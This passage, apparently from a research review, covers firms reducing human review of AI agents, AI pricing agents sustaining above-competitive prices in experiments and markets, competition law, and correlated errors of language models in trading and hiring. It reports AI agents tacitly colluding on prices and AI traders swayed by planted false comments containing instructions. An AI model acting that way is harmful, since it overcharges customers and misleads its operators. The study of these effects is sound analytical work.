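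Competition could plausibly push firms to drop human review, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the volume of work. Anthropic's figures imply that its main internal platform produces 50 million to 100 million records a week. Even at the lower figure, reading each record for one minute would take more than 20,000 full-time employees, whom a company would not hire even if it had no competitors. Competition probably has more influence on how many agents a company runs and whether it slows them down when review falls behind than on whether people read everything.

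AI companies also lack most of the protections that would keep review in place at the lender. Much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on the public. Customers can see the finished model but not how carefully people supervised the agents that helped build it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, existing and proposed laws mostly don't require companies to disclose how much review they have handed over to AI. Their report recommends a reporting standard that would include tests with planted flaws, like the invoice errors described earlier, to measure how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Outside testers have tried this on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors, but no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

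Unlike the AI companies, a supermarket or an insurer probably doesn't believe that a lead of a few months will let it dominate its industry forever, and its mistakes are more likely to cost it money directly. The AI companies' experience shows that a firm can hand over most of its review within a year or two, but it is a poor guide to how many other firms will want to.

### Direct evidence on competition

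To find out whether competition reduces human review, a researcher would need to compare similar firms that face different amounts of competition. For example, she could measure how many loans people check before and after a fast online lender enters some regions but not others. Figures on how many firms use AI can't replace this comparison.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) comes closer to the question. It examines governance documents, public statements and reports about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and concludes that competition can reduce the influence of ethical oversight while leaving it formally in place. For example, shorter development cycles leave less time for review, and ethics teams may be able to advise but not to stop a release. Review could plausibly lose real authority in these ways.

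However, the study is weak evidence about the effect of competition. All four companies face intense competition, so the study has no companies under less competition for comparison. Frimpong chose companies with well-known disputes over oversight, and those disputes might have arisen from disagreements among managers or pressure from investors rather than from competition. The study also examines how companies develop AI products, which may have little bearing on how a retailer reviews its prices.

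The case that competition erodes human review in ordinary firms rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. That reasoning is enough to locate the danger in fast markets where outsiders bear the losses and can't see how decisions are made, but not to estimate how many firms are in that position or how quickly they will give up review.

### Why people may keep their place for longer

The competitive argument assumes that a firm with fewer people in charge will be faster or cheaper, which may be false even when AI is better than people at most individual tasks. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, show why with a model of how people and AI agents form firms. The model distinguishes agents' competence at tasks from their coordination, which is how well they work together as a firm grows.

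In the paper's main example, a firm needs both coding and writing. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The model combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either score is low, so a coder or writer alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5. An AI system that scored 4 at both would be more than twice as competent as either person alone, but less competent than the team. Adding more copies of the system wouldn't help, because they would all have the same strengths and weaknesses.

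Coordination limits how large a firm can usefully become. With the example's formula, output per agent is highest at about eight agents when coordination is 0.80 and at 34 when it is 0.95. Once coordination passes 1, a larger firm always produces more per agent. While AI's coordination remains below that level, improvements in its task skills can make human coordinators more valuable. In one version of the example, AI is better than everyone at both tasks but coordinates less well than the best people, and coordinators earn more than specialists. A firm that kept people who can direct AI agents would then have a competitive advantage.

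Imas and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which teams of AI agents lost information as they passed work along and failed at many tasks. Some of this evidence is already old. In September 2026 OpenAI used around 10,000 coordinated agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. But Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that month that coordination accounted for less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs, and he gave most of the credit to single agents' ability to work for a long time. Mathematical proofs are also easier to check than most of a company's work.

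In the model, sudden change can follow a long period with little change. In another version, AI scores 4 at both tasks and its coordination gradually improves from 0.80. All twelve human specialists have jobs at first. When coordination reaches about 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms, and the number of specialists employed falls from twelve to zero at once. Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts, and nobody knows where real AI systems stand on their scale. The model also has no separate role for reviewers, so its relevance to review is indirect. It shows that removing people can make a firm less competitive, but that this disadvantage can disappear abruptly.

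Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a different reason to expect slower change. They think AI will transform society and keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by the technology. A bank that wants to automate its lending has to reorganise departments, satisfy regulators and persuade staff, and a better model does little to speed this up. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, had gone further. It predicted that the largest economic effects would take decades, that people and organisations would mostly remain in control, and that controlling AI would become a growing part of people's jobs.

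Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If the gap persists, firms will probably give up review first where they can measure results easily, such as in routine stock orders. A firm that removed people from open-ended decisions, such as which products to develop, might make worse decisions and lose money. Competition would then encourage firms to keep review in many of the decisions where human judgement matters most, as long as each firm noticed its mistakes in time and bore the losses itself.

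Organisations change slowly, but this is a stronger reason to expect slow adoption of AI than to expect human review to last. A bank may need years to put an AI system into its lending process. Once the system is running, removing the person who approves each loan may take only a change of settings, as it did when Anthropic stopped asking users of its coding agent to approve each action. Some approvals will survive because regulators require them or because nobody gets around to removing them. But a bank that already has the system running can drop the approval step whenever a faster competitor appears.

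## How AI pricing changes market prices

When a firm lets software set its prices, market prices also depend on the responses of its rivals, who may also use software. Prices can then settle above the competitive level without any agreement between the firms. Experiments have repeatedly produced this result, but it depends on what information each program has, which model it uses and how many sellers there are.

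### Why rivals may not undercut each other

Two grocers on the same street sell identical strawberries. Sixty customers a day each buy one punnet from the cheaper shop, or divide equally if the prices match. Each grocer adds a whole-dollar mark-up to her costs, and nobody will pay a mark-up above $4. The numbers come from a laboratory game in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025).

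If both grocers add a mark-up of $4, each sells 30 punnets and earns $120 a day. If one cuts her mark-up to $3, she wins all 60 customers and earns $180. If the shops competed for only one day, both should therefore cut. At a mark-up of $2, each earns $60, and neither gains by cutting to $1 because selling to all 60 customers would also earn $60. The competitive price is one at which each seller does the best she can in a single round given her rival's price, so here it includes a mark-up of at most $2.

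But the shops open again tomorrow. Suppose that after any cut, both grocers charge a mark-up of $1 for one day and then return to $4. The grocer who cuts gains $60 today, but tomorrow she earns $30 instead of $120. Write δ for the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow. Keeping the price high is better for her when

90δ ≥ 60,

so δ must be at least two thirds. If her rival would instead sell at cost forever, cutting earns her $180 once and nothing afterwards, while keeping the price high is worth 120/(1 − δ). In that case δ need only be one third. Few people discount tomorrow's money that heavily, so either threat is enough to hold prices up.

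Economists call this tacit collusion. The grocers don't have to speak to each other, but each has to notice when the other cuts its price and expect a response if it cuts its own. They also have to reach $4 in the first place. The theory shows that high prices can last, but it doesn't predict whether two particular sellers or programs will reach them.

Software makes retaliation much faster. Suppose the shops are open for 12 hours and the rival's software matches any cut after one hour. The grocer who cuts to $3 earns an extra $5 in the first hour, then loses $2.50 in each of the other 11 because both shops now charge less. She ends the day $22.50 worse off, so simple price matching is enough to discourage her.

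### Self-learning algorithms

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that programs can reach high prices by trial and error. They used Q-learning, an older technique in which a program keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price in each situation. With two sellers, 15 possible prices and a memory of one round, there were 225 situations and 3,375 entries in the table. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

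new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

Here α determines how quickly new results replace old ones. The program picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

The pricing programs had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate. Across the settings Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a monopolist controlling both sellers would have made. After a price cut, they charged low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones. The extra profit mostly disappeared when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to future profits. This is good evidence that the threat of retaliation kept prices high, because programs that had failed to learn how to compete would probably have charged high prices in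 those conditions too.

With typical settings, learning took about 850,000 rounds, or 97 years if the program set one price an hour. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the simulation might not resemble its market.

Learning algorithms other than Q-learning often end up competing. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven of them in every combination in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price. Because Q-learning was not among the seven, this doesn't contradict the 2020 result, but it suggests that self-learning software has no general tendency to collude.

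### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that the software raised margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) only at stations with local rivals. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. Better demand forecasts would also have helped stations without rivals, so the increase probably came from weaker competition.

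In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins rose by about 38 percent, or 3.2 cents a litre, when both stations in a two-station market adopted pricing software. The increase began about a year after adoption. They found no change where only one station adopted it. Where both did, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, the same response that makes price cuts unprofitable for the grocer.

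No public record showed which stations used the software. Assad and colleagues inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks, which probably misclassified some stations. They also couldn't see how the software worked. The year-long delay is consistent with programs slowly learning to collude, but a fixed rule of matching every price cut might also have raised margins once station managers noticed that cutting no longer won customers.

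### Language models

Language models don't need the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, showed it both sellers' past prices and its own sales, and let it leave notes for its next turn. They didn't tell it how demand worked or that its rival was software.

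Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for AI pricing agents, and prices ended above the competitive level under both. One set mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. The other left this out and repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. Prices were substantially higher under the second set, and profits came close to those of a monopoly. A manager could easily write either version without thinking of collusion.

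To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This caused the agent to set substantially higher prices. But only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned price wars, so concern about them is unlikely to fully explain the high prices. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, which suggests that better reasoning alone won't bring prices down.

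Similar behaviour appears outside shops. Fish and colleagues got comparable results when their agents bid in auctions. They also cite Dou, Goldstein and Ji, who found that speculators trading with Q-learning programs could sustain profits above the competitive level. Other investors bear the losses in that case. Trading programs that make the same mistakes at the same time are a separate danger.

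### What the agent can see

How a firm connects a model to its market can matter as much as the model itself. Bichler and colleagues compared two arrangements in their market where the seller with the lowest price wins every customer. In one, the agent read a full record of past prices each round, including its rival's, and then set a single price. Two of these agents kept prices high, and customers received only 15 percent of the total gains from trade.

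In the other arrangement, the agent saw only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it assigned a probability to each possible price, and a simple program drew the actual prices from that distribution. A firm might prefer this method because it uses the model less often and so costs less. Two of these agents moved towards the competitive price, and customers received 95 percent of the gains.

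To find the cause of the difference, Bichler and colleagues started with the high-price arrangement, in a market with slightly different products, and changed one feature at a time. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level, so the random draws were not the main reason. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each roughly halved the increase over the competitive price, and doing both reduced it further. These effect sizes are rough because each test had only five runs and the results varied widely. The direction makes sense, because an agent that can't see a rival's price will find it harder to notice a price cut and respond.

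Hiding a rival's prices from a pricing agent does not reliably restore competitive prices. In one run by Bichler and colleagues, an agent with the full record faced an agent that set probabilities every round and could see its rival's prices. The agent with the full record stayed at the highest allowed price for the last 100 rounds, while the other matched it or charged slightly less and earned 66 percent of the profit. When the researchers hid the rival's prices from the second agent, the average price fell by about a quarter but stayed well above the competitive level, because that agent could still learn from its own sales that high prices were profitable. Each result comes from a single run, so it does not show how often such outcomes occur.

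Firms may also adopt language models to charge less. The agent that worked from summaries earned 71 to 72 percent of the profit when competing against ordinary learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting them. Customers may therefore benefit when the first firm in a market adopts such an agent, but lose later if its rivals adopt agents that keep prices high.

### When sellers differ

Many of these experiments used identical agents, which makes it easier for them to respond to each other predictably. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when sellers differ. They used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and told some agents to maximise long-term profit and others to consider only current profit.

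| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
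| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit the strawberry example. A short-sighted seller gives little weight to tomorrow's losses, so it has more reason to cut its price. A seller that can't observe its rivals' prices can't reliably punish a price cut. The rise with three agents is the exception. Part of the reason may be that the competitive price tends to fall as sellers join a market, so the same high price is further above it. With five agents, the increase almost disappeared.

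Using models from different companies is a less reliable protection. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in each market and ran them on the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI. When all four sellers used Anthropic's Claude, they captured 79 percent of the extra profit available to a monopolist, compared with 72 percent for Google's Gemini and 24 percent for DeepSeek. When all four used OpenAI's GPT, they earned slightly less than the competitive profit because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, which hurt both customers and sellers.

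On average, mixed markets captured 31 percent of the extra profit and uniform ones 40 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The particular combination mattered more. Two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers captured 92 percent, while a fully mixed market, with one seller of each kind, captured only 2 percent. Lee describes the fully mixed market as significantly less collusive than the average uniform one, but the difference is not significant after correcting for the number of combinations tested. According to Lee's summary, *Institutional AI* (2026), which had pairs of models choose how much to produce, also found that pairs from different companies restricted competition about as much as identical pairs.

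Some of the high prices in Lee's experiment look more like poor decisions than collusion. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, although the monopoly price was 2.05. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price never came down, and the sellers earned less than half what they would have by competing. Lee kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so stronger models might find the profitable price more often.

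The AI model that does most to raise prices may not be the one that profits. In markets where sellers used different AI models, Gemini tended to keep the highest price, while Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and won more customers. If a regulator fined only the seller that led the price increase, it could miss the sellers that gained most from it.

### When people can override the software

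People can also bring down high prices. Normann and colleagues had 300 participants play the strawberry game in five rounds of repeated competition. A third set their own prices throughout. Another third could hand all pricing in a game to an algorithm, and the rest could ask for its recommendations and override them. The algorithm charged the highest profitable price as long as its rival did, and charged a low price if the rival cut its own. Participants knew that the algorithm could raise their profits.

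In the last game, prices were significantly higher in the group with no algorithm than in either of the other groups. Participants had repeatedly undercut the algorithm's prices or overridden its advice, which discouraged others from using it. Participants were also more willing to adopt the algorithm when they could override it. The overrides protected customers from software that was working as intended, whereas human review usually protects a firm from its software's mistakes.

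The German stations that all adopted pricing software had the opposite result, perhaps because their managers didn't override it or because they faced the same rivals for years. Participants in a laboratory have less time to learn that undercutting rivals is unprofitable. A rule requiring a person to approve each price might therefore lower prices at first but have little effect once managers understood how the software raised profits.

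### Instructions, penalties and new competitors

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude, which Garra (2026) tested with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. A warning lowered prices, but they stayed above the competitive level. Prices came close to that level when Garra deducted the damages a seller could expect to pay for overcharging, and fell furthest when another active seller entered the market. In *Institutional AI*, a ban written into the agents' instructions didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

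*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) tested a stricter rule in markets where firms choose how much to produce. Language models again kept prices high by producing too little. The rule restored competitive prices by requiring only the few largest firms to choose their most profitable output given what the others had just produced. A real authority would find this rule difficult to enforce because it would need to know each firm's costs and how customers respond to prices.

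### Why competition law depends on agreement

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The two grocers break this law if they agree to charge a $4 mark-up, but generally not if each sees the other's price and decides not to undercut it, even though their customers pay the same in both cases.

A practical reason for this distinction is that a court can order sellers to stop meeting but can't sensibly order them to ignore each other's prices. A seller who cuts her price to match a rival is doing what competition requires. To forbid high prices, the court would have to work out what the competitive price should be.

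Pricing agents make it harder to distinguish collusion from independent pricing. With human sellers, investigators can look for messages and meetings. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, they would have found only an ordinary instruction to maximise profit. Managers may not know that their agent has stopped competing. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He was urging companies to understand their software, but his warning doesn't make independent pricing illegal.

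The same model produced both high and competitive prices depending on the information it had, so checking the instructions would not be enough either. Bichler and colleagues recommend testing the whole system against different rivals and keeping records of the model version, the data it received, its recommended prices and any human overrides. These records would help an authority find out why prices rose, even if it could not prove an agreement.

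### The RealPage cases

Authorities have a stronger case when competitors use the same software and supply it with private data, because the contracts and the exchange of data provide evidence that would not exist with two independent pricing agents. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department (2025) alleged that RealPage had collected commercially sensitive data from competing landlords and had monopolised, or tried to monopolise, the market for such software.

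RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025, and MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval in May 2026. Under it, RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate rents. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists further restrictions. RealPage may train its models only on private data at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. It must also remove or redesign features that limited price decreases, and accept a court-appointed monitor. According to PolicyRisk's summary, landlords must be able to reject recommended rents, and any automatic acceptance must follow limits each landlord has set.

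Renters have brought separate suits. On 15 October 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 property companies, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, a Swedish news report. The companies deny wrongdoing, and the court did not rule on the allegations, as FOX 4's *Texas renters* notes. The settlements therefore don't establish whether RealPage's software raised rents or whether its use was illegal. Realtid reports that the renters' claims against RealPage and the remaining defendants continue, although Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, treats the case as finished.

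The federal settlement mainly restricts the use of private data. A later judgment in the same case, published by the Justice Department, treats the asking rent that a landlord gives to any prospective tenant as public. Keppo and colleagues say their results support restricting shared data, and prices in their experiment fell when one seller had less of it. But the programs in the experiments by Calvano and Fish needed only their rivals' posted prices to keep their own high. Landlords with separate pricing agents could do the same by reading each other's advertisements.

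### New rules in California, New York and Europe

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing anyone to adopt the price such an algorithm recommends. It defines the term as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, whether public or private, to influence prices. The law also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The plaintiff must still prove a conspiracy or coercion to win, so the law probably doesn't cover two grocers whose AI agents independently avoid undercutting each other.

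A New York law that took effect in December 2025 bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting residential rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from two or more landlords. Prosecutors can therefore focus on how the software works instead of looking for evidence that landlords met. The law is harder to apply to a landlord whose own AI agent only reads public advertisements.

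Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held that travel agencies could be liable if they knew of a limit on discounts announced through their shared booking system and did nothing to distance themselves from it. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee. But EU law lets each firm adapt independently to what it sees its rivals doing, and two separate pricing agents can keep prices high by doing only that.

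## What happens when many firms rely on similar models

Pricing agents can keep prices high by responding to each other, but AI systems can also disturb a market without interacting if they make mistakes in the same cases and in the same direction. These correlated errors matter most where many firms' decisions add up, as when firms order from the same wholesaler or trade the same company's shares.

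### Why shared errors do not average out

Suppose 100 grocers buy strawberries from the same wholesaler. Each forecasts her sales with a typical error of 10 crates, and the errors are unrelated. Some grocers order too much and others too little, so most of the errors cancel. Their combined order typically differs from their combined sales by 100 crates, or one per shop.

Now every grocer switches to an AI system with a typical error of 6 crates. Each forecast improves, but because the systems are similar, their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The total is typically wrong by 426 crates, so the wholesaler runs short or throws fruit away more often.

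In general, if N systems each have an error variance of σ² (the square of the typical error) and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

This follows from adding the N variances, each equal to σ², and the N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and dividing by N². The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't depend on N. With a typical error of 6 and a correlation of 0.5, the second term equals 18, so the average error stays above 4.2 crates per shop however many grocers there are.

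The comparison depends on how independent the grocers' forecasts were before they used AI. People who watch the same weather forecast also make correlated errors. If the correlation between the grocers' own forecasts was 0.2, the old total was typically wrong by 456 crates, and AI made it slightly more accurate. To show that AI has made a total less accurate, we therefore need to estimate ρ for the people it replaced.

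Correlation also matters less when one firm's losses don't affect another's. If each grocer only throws away her own unsold fruit, the expected waste is the same whether the mistakes fall on one Saturday or on many.

### How similarly language models trade

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured these quantities for seven language models acting as traders. Each model responded to 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained, then compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

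The leftover part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging many models could not bring the variance below 0.010, which implies a correlation of a little under 0.5. The formula gives a variance of about 0.011 for an average of ten models, compared with 0.002 if the models were independent. Averaging even an unlimited number of these models reduces the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

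Pairs of more capable models were more correlated. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues take this as a sign that using more providers would not solve the problem, but the evidence is thin. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them would include only three pairs from the same company.

The leftover part of a trade includes reactions to the analysts' views, so it isn't necessarily a mistake either. Capable models may agree partly because they all interpret the analysts correctly. The lowest possible variance is ρσ², so a better model is riskier for the market only if ρ rises by a larger factor than σ² falls. Ross and colleagues show that ρ rises with capability but don't report what happens to σ². They have therefore identified a way in which better models could increase risk, but haven't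 shown that these ones do.

They also simulated a market in a single share, whose true value started at $100, jumped to $120 and then fell to $90. Some traders were copies of a language model with a rough estimate of the true value, and the rest bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. Random traders are a weak comparison, but the result does show that correlation can be useful when the information traders share is right, because their agreement moves the price to the right level faster.

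The result reversed when the shared information was wrong. In every round, each AI trader read eight comments claiming that its estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling it to use the lower figure. With only AI traders in the market, the average gap between the price and the true value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction just 42 percent of the time, whereas all three models had always done so with ordinary, mixed commentary.

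The test was severe, because the false comments were unanimous, never stopped and included an instruction. The market was also simulated and had no well-informed investors who could profit by buying an underpriced share. Still, all three models failed in much the same way, so using models from different companies may offer little protection if they all receive the same false news.

### When a better hiring algorithm lowers the total

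Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that firms can hire weaker applicants after they all switch to the same, more accurate algorithm. The loss comes from good applicants whom every firm overlooks.

A small example with invented numbers shows how. Two firms each hire one person from the same three applicants, one excellent and two ordinary. Each firm's manager has a 50 percent chance of ranking the excellent applicant first and otherwise ranks her last, independently of the other manager. An algorithm that both firms can buy has a 70 percent chance of ranking her first and otherwise ranks her last. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

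The table shows one firm's chance of hiring her. If both firms rely on their managers, one of them hires her 75 percent of the time, because she is overlooked only when both managers make a mistake. If both use the algorithm, she is hired 70 percent of the time, because the second firm has the same list as the first and repeats its mistake.

| | Rival uses its manager | Rival uses the algorithm |
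|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its manager | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each firm's chance falls from 37.5 to 35 percent. The sum of their chances is highest, at 85 percent, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its manager, but the firm using its manager would then want to switch.

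The loss disappears if the algorithm is good enough. If it had ranked her first 80 percent of the time, sharing it would have been better than using two managers. The danger is greatest for algorithms that are only somewhat better than people. Even then, the losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one, the firms' hires are worth about 4 percent less than if they had used people. In another, with three firms, the value per firm falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

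Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the best possible set of hires is worth at most twice what firms get when each chooses its own source of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) If firms choosing for themselves hire people who account for at least half of the best set's value, they lose at most half. Otherwise, at least half of that value lies in people who are still available when the firm that would hire them under the best arrangement takes its turn. Each firm could then expect to get at least its share of that value by switching to the advice it uses under the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

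The proof requires that any two applicants be at least as likely to appear in the right order as in the wrong one, whatever the rest of the list looks like. The all-or-nothing rankings in the example don't meet this condition, but the example's ratio, 85 to 70, is still well below two. A loss of half would be serious, but it is the worst case, and nothing suggests that real hiring is close to it.

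### Applicants whom every employer rejects

Overall results can stay steady while particular people do badly. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and an algorithm for each job used their results to recommend them or not. Employers usually rejected applicants it didn't recommend. Pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect many applications.

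Ten percent of people who applied for four positions received no recommendation, as did 4 percent of those who applied for ten. If each position had independently rejected 42 percent of its applicants, the average rate, these figures would have been about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. Bommasani and colleagues allowed for differences in rejection rates between positions and still found significantly more people with no recommendation than chance would produce.

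Some of this would happen without a shared vendor, because a weak applicant tends to fail with independent interviewers too. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and the companies' rejections looked independent of one another. But the researchers had made the applications about equally attractive, so the same ones were less likely to fail everywhere. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the vendor.

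Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its algorithms. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But when people applied for the kinds of positions that similar applicants chose, they had to apply for 25 to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Philosophers and economists disagree about how much it matters if many firms rely on similar models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) challenges the claim that a single algorithm raises the risk of exclusion, but argues for varied algorithms because together they provide more information, as long as each is as accurate as the single one. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that matching is more efficient when employers' rankings agree more. More agreement can also widen inequality if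 employers agree more about one group of applicants than another.

### Why firms may not be able to go back

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models financial markets in which people who rely on AI gradually lose their skill, making it difficult for firms to return to their own judgement if sharing an AI model turns out badly.

Suppose a fund manager's own analysis is worth $100,000 a year more to her than the AI's. But if every other fund uses AI, she may lose her job if she relies on her own analysis and it turns out to be wrong. She switches to AI once avoiding that risk is worth more than $100,000 a year to her. After several years without practice, her own analysis is worth only $40,000 a year more than the AI's, so she will not switch back until avoiding the risk is worth less than $40,000 a year. Between those two amounts, she keeps using whichever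 analysis she already relies on.

Without the loss of skill, both figures would be $100,000, and removing the pressure to conform would undo the dependence. Meng and Chen prove a general version of this for a class of market models. They acknowledge that other slow changes, such as reorganising a firm around AI, could have the same effect. The lender that dismissed its experienced reviewers was in a similar position.

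In the simulations, the move to shared dependence took about 8 years and the return took more than 15. These times depend on the assumed rate of skill loss, which comes from research on memory and on airline pilots rather than on investors. The model doesn't always lead to complete dependence. In one 20-year run, the share of institutions using AI rose from 10 percent to only about 40 percent.

### Which remedies work in simulations

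One possible remedy is to make the advice more varied. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tested this in a simulated stock market where AI agents managed many clients' savings. The agents chose shares using views that came partly from a few model providers. They also followed automatic risk rules, such as selling when prices became volatile or a client's losses reached a limit. Kohli measured how far the agents pushed down the whole market over five days in the worst 1 percent of cases.

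| Remedy | Change in the market-wide fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | No measurable change |
| Random variation in each agent's advice | Between no change and 12% larger |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Varying the risk rules between clients | 52% smaller |
| Slower trades, varied rules and a cap on agents' trading | 63% smaller |

Varying the advice did little because agents mostly use their opinions of shares to move money from one company to another. Agents with the same opinions crowd into the same shares but don't sell the whole market. Risk rules can cause market-wide selling because they make many agents cut their holdings of all shares at the same time. Random variation made matters worse by causing the agents to trade far more. The strongest variation left clients worse off by the equivalent of about 2.3 percent a year.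 The last remedy in the table had no measurable cost to clients.

Using more providers helped when only one of them failed. False information pushed the market down by about 1 percent when it reached a provider serving 80 percent of agents, compared with 0.2 percent when it reached one of ten equal providers. When it reached every provider, the number of providers made almost no difference. This fits what Ross and colleagues found but doesn't independently confirm it, because Kohli used their estimate to set the correlation between models.

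In Meng and Chen's simulations, changing how firms use AI also worked better than changing the models. Limiting each institution's reliance on AI to 70 percent reduced volatility by 26 percent, while limiting how similar the AI systems' signals could be helped only modestly. Restricting trading speed backfired, because fast AI traders withdrew and slower ones couldn't replace them. This need not contradict Kohli's result for slower trades, because Kohli spread out each client's own orders and did not model other traders who might leave the market.

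The agents in both simulations follow fixed rules instead of using language models, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The reason varied advice fails is more likely to apply to real language models, because it depends on how the agents use the advice rather than on which model gives it.

### What financial regulators say

The Financial Stability Board (2024), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warned that AI could make markets more correlated and financial firms more dependent on outside suppliers. Either could increase the risk to the whole financial system. The board thought existing rules dealt with many of these dangers but might not be comprehensive enough.

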